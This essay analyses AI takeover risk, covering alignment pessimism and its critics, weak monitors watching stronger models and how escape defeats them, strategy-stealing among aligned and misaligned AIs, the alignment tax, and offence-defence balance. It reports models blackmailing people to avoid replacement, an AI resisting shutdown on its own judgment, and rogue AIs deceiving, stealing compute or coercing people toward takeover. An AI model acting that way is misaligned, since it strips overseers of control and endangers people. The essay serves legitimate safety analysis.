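Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can produce an aligned AI with anything like current techniques. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out and criticises their argument. According to the argument, developers adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well, but they cannot tell from those numbers what its aims are. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently. Those goals may only partly match the intended ones, just as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up craving ice cream.

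While an AI is weak, it may pursue a slightly wrong goal and still look obedient. A superintelligence would have options that never came up in training, and some of them might satisfy its actual goal in ways that harm people. Its developers might not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to engineers who discover a defect in their space probe only after launch.

MIRI's *The Problem* adds that choosing the right goal would not be enough, because developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a network or confirming that it is there. Training acts on behaviour and shapes the goals behind it only indirectly. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively.

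Kraus replies that the argument depends heavily on analogies. Evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He also finds no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI that nobody can stop. If abilities grow in small steps, developers can correct their methods along the way.

Another weak point is the step from unintended goals to catastrophe. Power is useful for almost any goal, but Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that we can infer little from this about how much power an AI would seek, or what it would sacrifice to get it. A father wants some money and influence so that he can look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc is answering other philosophers, though MIRI makes much the same inference. His point makes extinction less certain, but an AI with unintended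 goals that would never destroy humanity may still be useless for defending it.

Recent experience partly supports both sides. In January 2026, Leike reported that simple additions to the training data had reduced one group of dangerous behaviours, including blackmailing people to avoid being replaced, to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Mythos 5's attacks came six months later. Anthropic's next models behaved much better in tests, as Leike would expect. But the episode also fits MIRI's complaint that developers remove the faults they have seen without instilling the goal they want.

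Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. But optimists and pessimists agree about what remains untested. Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, expects many current methods to start failing once models far exceed human ability. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

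MIRI's 90 percent estimate seems too high, since it requires that methods now improving with each generation stop working before anyone can replace them. But nobody has shown how to align a superintelligence, and there is a serious possibility that no developer can, though the probability is perhaps lower than the 50 percent in the example.

### Aligning a human-level AI first

Leike argues that if people have an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. People can still follow such an AI's work, and if humans could eventually solve the problem, so could the AI.

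*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, describes two ways this could work. In the more demanding one, the first AI has to pass a "god emperor test", which most people would fail: given total power, it would still leave democratic institutions in charge. The second needs only an AI that reliably follows instructions on machine-learning research projects that would take experts a year. Developers ask it to build an AI they can trust with two-year projects, then repeat the process. Each AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor, and the work going into oversight grows with the difficulty. Ten thousand such AI researchers running at ten times human speed could do more in months than the whole field has done so far.

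Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI able to solve the problem would already be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They think it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses. The reply to them suggests that thousands of merely competent AI researchers might together achieve as much. It also raises the question of why an AI that follows instructions on one-year projects in training would betray people on similar projects afterwards.

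*Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us?* raises a different objection, that AI can safely do this work only if people could have done it without AI. That seems too strong. A mathematician can check many proofs that she could never have found, and AI labour would be very useful if people could recognise a good solution. The main dispute is over whether they could. Leike thinks researchers can measure much of the progress, for example by counting how often an automated auditor gets a model to misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such measures are only proxies for alignment, and that people misjudge how good the proxies are. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on training AIs for tasks without clear right answers, despite a lot of effort. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that the approach has a real chance of success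 but could fail in many ways.

The plan would also make AIs more alike. If one trusted researcher designs the next generation and other companies adopt the results, the world moves closer to the case where all developers share one method. Success could give almost everyone an aligned AI, but an undetected flaw in the first researcher could also spread to every defender. Separate research programmes that start from different models and check each other's findings would reduce that risk, but they would duplicate work and slow progress.

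### Defenders that need less alignment

Some proposals try to avoid needing a defender that is both aligned and highly capable. The simplest is to have weaker AIs watch stronger ones, because people find weaker AIs easier to trust. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast models could continuously review a powerful AI's memory, messages and outputs. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected. Yudkowsky and Soares see a dilemma, because the monitor must be clever enough to recognise every trick but not so capable that it becomes a threat itself.

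Access to the stronger AI eases the dilemma. A bank's auditor can catch a cleverer fraudster by examining all the accounts. Similarly, a monitor inside a company can read everything the stronger model writes and have people halt it. That advantage shrinks as models learn to think without writing anything down, and it disappears when a model escapes, because the monitor can no longer inspect its messages or memory. Weak monitors are therefore better at preventing escapes than at dealing with models that have escaped.

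Bengio's more ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, which he is developing at LawZero, a non-profit. Its core, the Predictor, only estimates how likely statements are to be true, whereas an ordinary AI agent chooses actions to achieve a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains how the Predictor could screen other AIs' actions. Before an agent acts, for instance by installing a software update, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause harm. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system blocks the action or substitutes another.

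Such a guard would be useless if it had its own aims and skewed its estimates to serve them. LawZero tries to prevent this by training the Predictor on text that separates what somebody claimed from what is true, so that it can learn about people's motives without imitating them. The developers also avoid rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that this would work. To be dangerous, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many different questions. Such patterns are rare among networks before training begins, and the training never directly rewards them. Bengio proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, given assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare such Predictors are. If dangerous patterns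 are common in real networks, or training favours them indirectly, the proof does not apply.

Even an honest Predictor could do only part of a defender's job. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves open whether the guard would be fully safe against an agent that hides its goals, and *AI Safety* (2026) calls for independent verification and operational controls around it. The guard also protects only against AIs whose operators install it, so it would not stop a rogue AI running on stolen servers. The Predictor could help people predict what a rogue AI might do next, but somebody would have to build it into an agent to pursue the rogue AI at machine speed. Bengio's guarantees don't prevent anyone from building such an agent, and people would then have to ask whether it was aligned.

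Scientist AI is still attractive because it might fail for different reasons from other approaches. In the version of the example where all five developers share one method, a sixth developer using that method would add nothing. A project with a different method and an independent 20 percent chance of success would raise the probability of at least one success from 20 to 36 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice, since any such project would share some data and techniques with the rest. The project would also have to keep up with the leading companies, which spend heavily and move fast.

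The remaining option is to refrain from building AIs that nobody can align. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than…*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once it understands far better how to do so. Bengio observes that if the world could coordinate perfectly, solving alignment would not be strictly necessary, because everyone could avoid the dangerous experiments. He doesn't expect such coordination to come easily from billions of people with competing interests, and an enforced ban has its own difficulties.

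Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that they are needed to defend against other people's AI. If nobody can align those models, the argument fails, because each new model adds a possible attacker and no defender. The argument holds only for a developer with good evidence that its own AI is aligned, and a developer whose attempt at alignment had failed without its noticing would also believe it had that evidence.

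## How large a majority of aligned AIs is needed

If only some developers produce aligned AIs, aligned and misaligned AIs will coexist, and the outcome will depend partly on each side's resources. The best argument that a majority is enough comes from game theory. It implies that people and aligned AIs who together hold 99 percent of the world's resources can expect to keep about 99 percent of its influence. The argument is valid for a certain kind of game, so the dispute is over how closely the real contest resembles that game.

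### From board games to coalitions

Mathematicians use an argument called strategy-stealing to prove that in some games the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she had moved second, because the extra cross can only help her. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the strategy cannot exist. The proof does not show how to play the game well.

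Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar symmetry argument about groups of players in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action, and the rules divide a prize of 1 among the players based on those actions and possibly on a fact that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proved that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows how the other players choose their actions.

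To prove this, suppose 80 players face 20 opponents. The 80 split into four teams of 20, and each team chooses its actions by the same method as the opponents. All five teams now play the same way, so by symmetry they have the same expected share. The opponents therefore get at most a fifth, and the 80 players get the rest.

The guarantee weakens when the larger group doesn't divide evenly into teams the size of the smaller one. If 65 players face 35, they can form only one team of 35, so they can be sure of only half the prize. A comment under Taylor's post points out that no better guarantee is possible, and a small game shows why. Five players start with a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and the others split the money. Two players agree to choose different colours, so one of them always wins. If the other three split two and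 one, the pair ends up with $2.50 of the $5. If all three choose the same colour, the pair takes everything. Three-fifths of the players therefore can't get more than half the money, because the other two always have someone on the less popular colour.

A group with fewer than half the players has no useful guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone picks a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number share the prize. Any majority that secretly agrees on a random number can expect to win at least 99.9 percent of the prize. If 51 of 100 equally powerful AIs were misaligned and worked together, the 49 aligned ones might therefore end up with almost nothing.

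Taylor called the first result good news if a large majority of powerful AIs are aligned. She said its main weakness is that the majority must know its opponents' methods well enough to copy them, and in the real world the value of an action depends on the agent's position. Buying a plot of land, for example, is worth more to some buyers than to others because of what they already own next door. She thought it unclear how to adapt another agent's plan to a different starting position.

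### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied Taylor's result to AI. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 percent. If the humans form 99 equal groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans would then have 99 percent of the influence in total, even if the groups did not cooperate.

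This assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power. Christiano includes this condition because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an unaligned AI may know exactly what it wants.

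He admits he has no clean argument for the premise but thinks it plausible enough to be the default. Much influence comes from owning things, and an aligned AI can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one while paying the profits into a different bank account. Some strategies work by helping allies, for instance by trading mainly with those who share one's values. A majority can copy these from a minority, since it has at least as many potential allies, but not the reverse. Other strategies are hard for anyone to copy. If a faction exploits the obscure rules of a particular parliament, for example, its rivals might have to set up a different parliament to counter it.

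Even if the premise holds, the unaligned AI keeps its 1 percent of the influence, so the argument suggests that aligned AI can outcompete such systems, not that it can remove them. The 99 percent is also an average, so it could mean either that people are certain to keep 99 percent of the influence or that they have a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. Those two situations are very different for people who want to prevent a takeover.

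### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considers alignment the most important. If smart AIs inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building a very smart AI would help only people who wanted paperclips. A well-meaning company with misaligned AIs therefore adds nothing to the aligned majority, however much computing power it owns.

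Several of the other failures arise because some aims are easier to pursue than others. Large institutions may work best when they pursue short-term measures such as profit, which would favour those measures over goods that are harder to measure. Each generation also replaces some of its predecessors' values, and a sixteenth-century nobleman with firm views about the future could have done little to prevent this. Christiano worries less about this failure, since people today benefited from the freedom to depart from earlier values. AIs with simple, explicit goals may be able to bargain with one another more easily than people can. Some values may be easier to argue for, and so spread by persuasion whether or not they are better. Christiano also mentions the stranger possibility that many civilisations like ours exist inside computer simulations, in which case he has little idea which strategies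 would be best.

A more practical weakness is that aligned AIs need to keep people alive, because people want to live and need time to work out what they want their AIs to do. An unaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and the defenders would gain nothing by making the same threat. Christiano notes that the asymmetry might also favour people, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure. People could survive a long shutdown of the world's data centres, but the defending AIs run in data centres too, so people would have to finish the fight without them.

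A subtler attack is to manipulate people rather than kill them. If an AI does whatever Paul wants, a rival who can manipulate Paul can redirect the AI without tampering with it. People could protect themselves by not talking to anyone, but then they could hardly live normal lives or supervise anything.

A minority can gain by making threats. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1 percent of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. It has little to lose by carrying out the threat, but the majority would lose 99 times as much, so it can't credibly threaten the same. The majority might refuse, or it might decide that keeping half is better than losing everything. Taylor's proof does not cover this case, because her players divide a prize of fixed size and cannot destroy it. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, notes in a comment on Christiano's post that real bargaining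 under such threats could have unpredictable results.

Recklessness creates a similar imbalance. For example, a risky new technology might double the share of a group with 1 percent of the world's resources, but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. By using it, the group would raise its expected share from 1 percent to 1.98 percent. A group with 99 percent of the resources can't double its share. Even if the technology gave it everything else, the risk of extinction would keep its expected share at 99 percent. Only the small group has a reason to gamble, although everyone bears the risk. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because someone trying to kill everyone is more likely to succeed than someone reckless is to do it by accident. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that some people might build AIs to kill everyone, for example to end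 all suffering. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

The last failure is that people care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. Suppose the 99 percent invest a tenth of their resources in gaining influence and spend the rest on living well, while the unaligned 1 percent invests everything. The two sides then invest 9.9 percent and 1 percent of all resources, so the minority ends up with 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9 percent. If people always invest a tenth, they need about 91 percent of the resources to get half the influence, and 99.9 percent to limit the minority to about 1 percent of it.

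Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic argument intact. Wei Dai finds that too glib, since people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared far more about the long term, and by then much of the future's value could be gone. The danger is more immediate for defence, because a country can safely save little while its neighbours are peaceful only if it notices in time when that changes.

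Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were. He adds that a large majority can do better than copy the minority, because it can stop the minority, for instance by shutting down its AIs. Many readers who answered a poll attached to the post were more doubtful. The 23 respondents gave a median probability of 28 percent that the approximation is good enough to act on, and only four went above 50 percent. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but they include several full-time AI safety researchers.

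The approximation looks reasonable for peaceful competition over money and computing power, where both sides can follow similar plans, but poor for a conflict in which one side doesn't mind if everyone dies. Christiano's case therefore depends heavily on the option of stopping the minority, which requires finding the misaligned AIs before they are ready to fight.

### The alignment tax

A majority can also shrink over time. Suppose the aligned side starts with 99 times the resources of the misaligned side, but grows by 10 percent per period while the misaligned side grows by 20 percent. The ratio between them falls by a factor of 1.2/1.1 each period, so the lead is gone after

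ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1) ≈ 53 periods.

The misaligned side takes about 28 periods to go from 1 to 10 percent of the total and only 25 more to reach half.

A difference like this could come from an alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making an AI aligned rather than unaligned. The aligned side might test every new model for weeks before using it, let people review important decisions, or turn down profitable work that breaks the law. The next table shows how many periods pass before the aligned side loses its lead if the misaligned side grows by 20 percent every period.

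| Aligned share at the start | Aligned side grows 10% | Aligned side grows 15% | Aligned side grows 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 52 | 263 |
| 99% | 53 | 108 | 549 |
| 99.9% | 79 | 162 | 825 |

If the aligned side grows by 10 percent per period and the misaligned side by 20 percent, a 99 percent aligned share keeps the lead for about 53 periods. Raising that share to 99.9 percent adds only about 27 more. Cutting the gap in growth rates from ten percentage points to one makes the lead last about ten times as long, so in a long contest a small alignment tax helps more than a huge majority. The time people have to react also depends on the speed of growth. If a period is a year, 53 periods give them decades, but if it is a month, they have less than five years.

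A one-time alignment tax does far less harm. If the aligned side stops growing for five periods to solve a hard alignment problem, then matches the misaligned side's growth of 20 percent per period, the misaligned share rises from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent and stays there. Much therefore depends on whether developers can solve alignment once or must repeat the work for every new model. If each generation of models needs fresh tests and new methods, the tax will probably recur.

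According to the EA Forum's article, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Developers can be brought to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate. The tax can also be reduced, either by making existing methods easier to align or by developing methods that are already easy to align. Coordination matters because a careful developer who pays the tax alone falls behind those who don't.

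Some researchers think the alignment tax may be small or even negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the large tax researchers once predicted looks increasingly unlikely. It also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom disagreed that alignment work and capabilities work are mutually exclusive. One obvious reason to agree with them is that customers want an AI that does what they mean. But this reasoning applies less well to a fight against rogue AIs. A rogue AI can steal computing power, deceive suppliers and ignore damage to bystanders, and an aligned AI gives up those advantages even if customers prefer it.

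The example also assumes steady growth rates, which may be wrong in a way that helps the majority. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what happens if economies grow faster and faster once AI can do most human work. A country with an early lead would pull further ahead until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output. Similarly, if growth speeds up with size, a large aligned side might grow faster than a small misaligned one despite the tax. This works only if the aligned side shares its advances, since a hundred separate companies, each the same size as a rogue AI, would have no such advantage over it. The same effect would work against people if a misaligned AI got ahead.

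### Where the majority would come from

The size of the tax also affects how large the majority is. Holden Karnofsky argues that aligning AIs of roughly human ability might be cheap and easy. In that case most developers would do so, and aligned AIs would greatly outnumber misaligned ones even if companies and governments handled the problem clumsily. The aligned AIs could then help people to research alignment, find and patch security holes, and set and enforce standards for new models, which would make misaligned AIs rarer still. Misaligned AIs might also be less inclined to attack if they were unlikely to succeed.

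Karnofsky concedes that even heavily outnumbered misaligned AIs might cause an existential catastrophe, but he thinks people should be optimistic by default once aligned AIs have such a majority. He also points out that much depends on how AI improves AI. If it mainly produces more AIs of about the same ability, the aligned ones can multiply using fairly familiar methods. If it mainly produces far more capable AIs, developers have to solve a harder alignment problem almost at once, and the old majority may matter little.

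In a comment on Christiano's post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepts that humans would probably keep at least 99 percent of resources if they already held that share, had solved alignment and didn't fight among themselves. But he asks how they would get that share. He usually worries about scenarios in which developers fail to solve alignment and release their AIs anyway, which would leave misaligned AIs with most of the resources. He can imagine a 99 percent majority if developers have mostly solved alignment and misaligned AIs appear only by accident or through malice.

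A 99 percent majority is therefore partly evidence that the hardest work is already done, so it shouldn't reassure us about a world in which developers are still failing. If the chance of success differs greatly between careful and careless developers, as it seems to with current models, we should expect a more modest majority, and the examples above show that a modest majority can disappear quickly.

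### Can an AI that defers to people keep up?

Part of the tax may be hard to avoid, because an aligned AI has to answer to people. Wei Dai argues that deferring to people conflicts with long-term success, because people make mistakes. An AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that applies superhuman planning directly to its goal, especially if hostile AIs exploit them. People may not recognise the value of a resource, such as a technology that takes years to develop, or understand the cleverest strategies well enough to approve them.

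Christiano replies that he is thinking of an AI whose user tells it something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than a detailed order such as "start a car company". The AI would look for plans in the same way as the unaligned AI does, using the same facts about how to gain influence, so it would not have to watch its opponent and copy each move. If users expect the resources that rivals are gathering to be more useful than their own, their AI serves them better by gathering those resources too.

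Wei Dai responds with the analogy of a human playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human may know that the opponent is getting better positions and still be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to hand every decision to an AI that plays to win and disregards the human's own ideas about how to play.

The chess example may help Christiano more than Wei Dai intends. A player can let a computer choose every move and still keep the right to stop the game. Defending AIs could have similar freedom in work that does little harm, such as patching software. This is harder when the means matter as well as the result, such as when a rogue AI is running on a hospital's servers. People should then decide what to do, but the rogue AI can act while they discuss it. People could make some of these decisions in advance, as armed forces do with rules of engagement, but a clever opponent would look for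 situations that the rules don't cover.

Giving the AI too much room to interpret its instructions is also dangerous. Christiano wants it to serve the preferences its users would have after reflection, not simply whatever they say at the moment. Wei Dai points out that such an AI might decide, rightly or wrongly, that its users would on reflection want it to keep running, and then resist when they try to switch it off. Christiano accepts that developers may want to make AIs corrigible in every case as a precaution, even where users would on reflection prefer otherwise. For a defending AI that precaution seems worthwhile, because an AI that overrules its users for their own good is hard to distinguish from one that has gone rogue.

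### When the winning values are bad ones

Solving alignment would not remove every disadvantage that aligned AIs face. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the disadvantages of having to point an AI at good values from the disadvantages of the values themselves. An AI that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both, even if developers could build either equally easily. People would reject other strategies that might work well because they involve suffering or tyranny. Agents that don't stop to think about whether they are doing wrong may also move faster. Wei Dai had earlier suggested that an unaligned AI could deliberately use cruel methods so that its opponents won't copy them, though Christiano was not sure this is possible.

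Carlsmith is more optimistic about conflicts that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races. All sides would prefer a deal, and better technology may help them make and keep one. A deal is impossible with what he calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as they can. A locust might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. The locust likes burning resources, whereas an AI that wanted to make paperclips would regard that as waste and could agree to avoid it.

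How much this matters depends on whether attackers in space have the advantage. A commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that space warfare favours the defender, so ignoring the locusts might lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. A rogue AI on Earth could have a similar advantage much sooner. It can run stolen servers until the owners notice, empty a stolen account in an hour and ruin the reputation of every company it impersonates. A defending AI is more constrained because it has to keep working with the same suppliers and customers.

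Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require substantial limits on competition, at least from agents with values like the locusts'. This could mean banning the creation of such agents, or limiting how far and how fast others may expand. The power to enforce such limits frightens him, because whoever holds it might use it to impose a tyranny or stop all change. A majority of aligned AIs faces the same tradeoff. The more completely it suppresses the minority, the less growth rates matter, but the more power it needs over everyone else.

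### What to count

Whether aligned AIs are in the majority depends on whether we count systems or computing power. Suppose that one developer has an aligned AI and 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, while four developers have misaligned AIs and 10 percent each. Only one in five systems is then aligned, but aligned AI has a majority of the computing power. For a contest of strength, computing power is the more useful measure because it limits how many copies of an AI can run, how fast they think and how quickly the developer can train something better.

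The number of different systems still matters, because copies of one model share its flaws. If every AI in the world is a copy of a model that people are 99 percent confident is aligned, there is a 99 percent chance that all the AIs are aligned, not a 99 percent majority of aligned AIs.

Counting copies can mislead too, because most aligned AIs will be doing work other than defence. If 99 of every 100 copies are aligned, but only 1 percent of the aligned ones work on defence while every misaligned copy attacks, there are about as many defenders as attackers. People could move other copies to defence in an emergency, but a copy that has been answering customers' questions may lack the access and tools it needs. The capability of each copy also matters, because a thousand weaker AIs may all miss a flaw that one stronger AI would find.

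Access to institutions is harder to measure than computing power, and sometimes more important. An AI that works with the government, banks and data centre owners can have a rogue AI's accounts frozen and its machines switched off. A rogue AI with the same number of chips has to get what it needs by theft or deception. Taylor's symmetric game leaves out this advantage for the aligned side. But the advantage lasts only while the institutions work and people control them, so an attacker has good reason to attack them first.

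No single scale combines all this. Carlsmith remarks that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Likewise, a side with most of the computing power may win a race to develop new technology but still be unable to stop a small group from releasing a pathogen. The majority that matters is a majority of the resources that decide the particular contest, and the defenders may not get to choose the contest.

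## When attack is easier than defence

A side with far more computing power can still lose if attacking costs much less than defending. The offence–defence balance is the amount a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. If it takes $10 million to stop $1 million worth of attacks, aligned AIs with nine times the resources of the misaligned ones don't have enough to defend against them.

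Security scholars developed the idea of an offence-defence balance to study wars between states. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The balance depends on the kind of attack, so no single figure applies to AI. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They think attacking is often easier, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything.

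### Two kinds of contest

Superior numbers help most when two forces meet directly. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much. Suppose that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate equal to the enemy's numbers times the enemy's quality, meaning how many opponents each unit destroys per minute. If one side has A units of quality a and the other has B units of quality b, then

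dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the higher value of quality times the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force deals more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more units. If 1,000 robots fight 500 equally good ones, the larger force wins with about 866 left. A side with a tenth of its enemy's numbers needs a hundredfold advantage in quality to draw.

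This favours an aligned majority, but only if the whole majority can join the fight. If the two sides must fight one pair at a time, as in a narrow passage, strength is quality times number, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs only a tenfold advantage in quality to match the other. A rogue AI inside one company's network faces only the defenders watching that network, however many others are elsewhere.

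In the other kind of contest, the attacker needs to succeed only once. A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 independent attempts, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. One that stops 99.9 percent has a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000. If the number of attempts rises tenfold, the defenders have to cut their failure rate to about a tenth to stay equally safe, and extra defenders help only if they lower that rate.

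Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats a failed method will probably fail again, while one who learns from failure will improve. The overall chance of success also depends on whether the attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and defenders catch and remove the attacker after half its failures. Its overall chance of success is about 2 percent. If they catch it after one failure in ten, the chance is about 9 percent, and if they never catch it, it will eventually succeed. A criminal hacker can often keep trying for years, but an AI may get only one attempt to escape if its developer catches it.

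### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can change as both sides spend more, although people often treat it as a fixed ratio. If $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million may not overcome $2 million. A wall along half a border does little good, because invaders can go round it, but doubling the spending on the wall closes the gap. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost.

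Their model of computer attacks concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software don't. If a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A at random and defenders find and fix D, the attackers can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

flaws left to use. The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws that defenders find | Flaws left to attackers who find as many | Flaws left to attackers who find a tenth as many |
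|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.1 |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the attackers, because two small random searches rarely find the same flaws. Later, the defenders find nearly all of them. If the defenders have a tenfold advantage in searching, the attackers' stock of usable flaws falls to a tenth at every stage. But one flaw may be enough for an attack, and in the middle stage the attackers still have two or three.

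The model assumes that the two searches are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders. Similarity between AIs, which could let misalignment spread from one to another, is therefore an advantage here. But programmers, and the AIs that write code for them, keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

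Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. In one version, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. Each point has room for one unit of troops from each side, and the attacker breaks through only where it outnumbers the defender by more than two to one. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With five on each side, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than twice that into any of them.

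They expect attack to gain first and defence later wherever four conditions hold. A fully defended point must be nearly impossible to break. The defender must be able to defend every point fully if it spends enough. If it spends less, there must still be gaps for an attacker to exploit. Finally, the attack must fail if it is stopped at every point, but achieve something if it gets through at any of them.

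Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, so 10 missiles score 2.5 hits on average and 100 score 25, even though the ship fires twice as many interceptors as there are missiles in both cases. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might come closer to forming a wall, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

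Better and cheaper AI has much the same effect as more spending by both sides. If this helps attackers first and defenders later, aligned AIs might be safe in the long run but would still have to survive the period in between, when a takeover would be permanent. Defenders can shorten that period by investing early. In the example with 100 flaws, defenders who fix 90 before any attacker starts looking never face attackers who have 25.

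### Can one weak domain undo the rest?

Some people who study AI risk describe the danger of uneven defences as a "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defenders' success in other domains doesn't help. For example, perfect computer security would not stop an epidemic.

The usual reply is to layer defences so that each layer covers the holes in the others. This works only if the layers fail independently and every attack must pass through all of them. Three such layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks let through only one in a thousand. If copies of one AI model run all three, their shared flaws could raise that to one in ten. And if an attacker can choose between three routes with defences that stop 99, 99 and 80 percent of attacks, it will choose the third and succeed one time in five, however safe the other two are.

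The theorem is true almost by definition, so its importance depends on whether any single domain is enough. Taking over is harder than causing a disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's prospects from those humanity can recover from, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people. An AI that cut off the world's electricity would do enormous damage, but it would also shut down the data centres it runs on.

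Most routes to takeover seem to require success in several domains. An AI might need to disable the people who could stop it, keep power stations running without them and deal with the survivors. Each step gives defenders another chance to stop it. An AI could need success in only one domain if people then did the rest for it, for instance because it had persuaded leaders to hand over control or made a threat so terrible that they gave in. When comparing domains, defenders should consider both how easily an attacker could win in each one and what else it would need to take over.

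### Biology

Biology is probably the domain where attackers have the greatest advantage. A disease spreads by itself, so an attacker doesn't have to spend more to reach more victims, whereas defenders have to protect billions of people. Grey and Segerie warn that AI could let a single motivated person do what used to take a team of experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is a reason to expect more potential attackers, but it isn't evidence of how well defences would hold.

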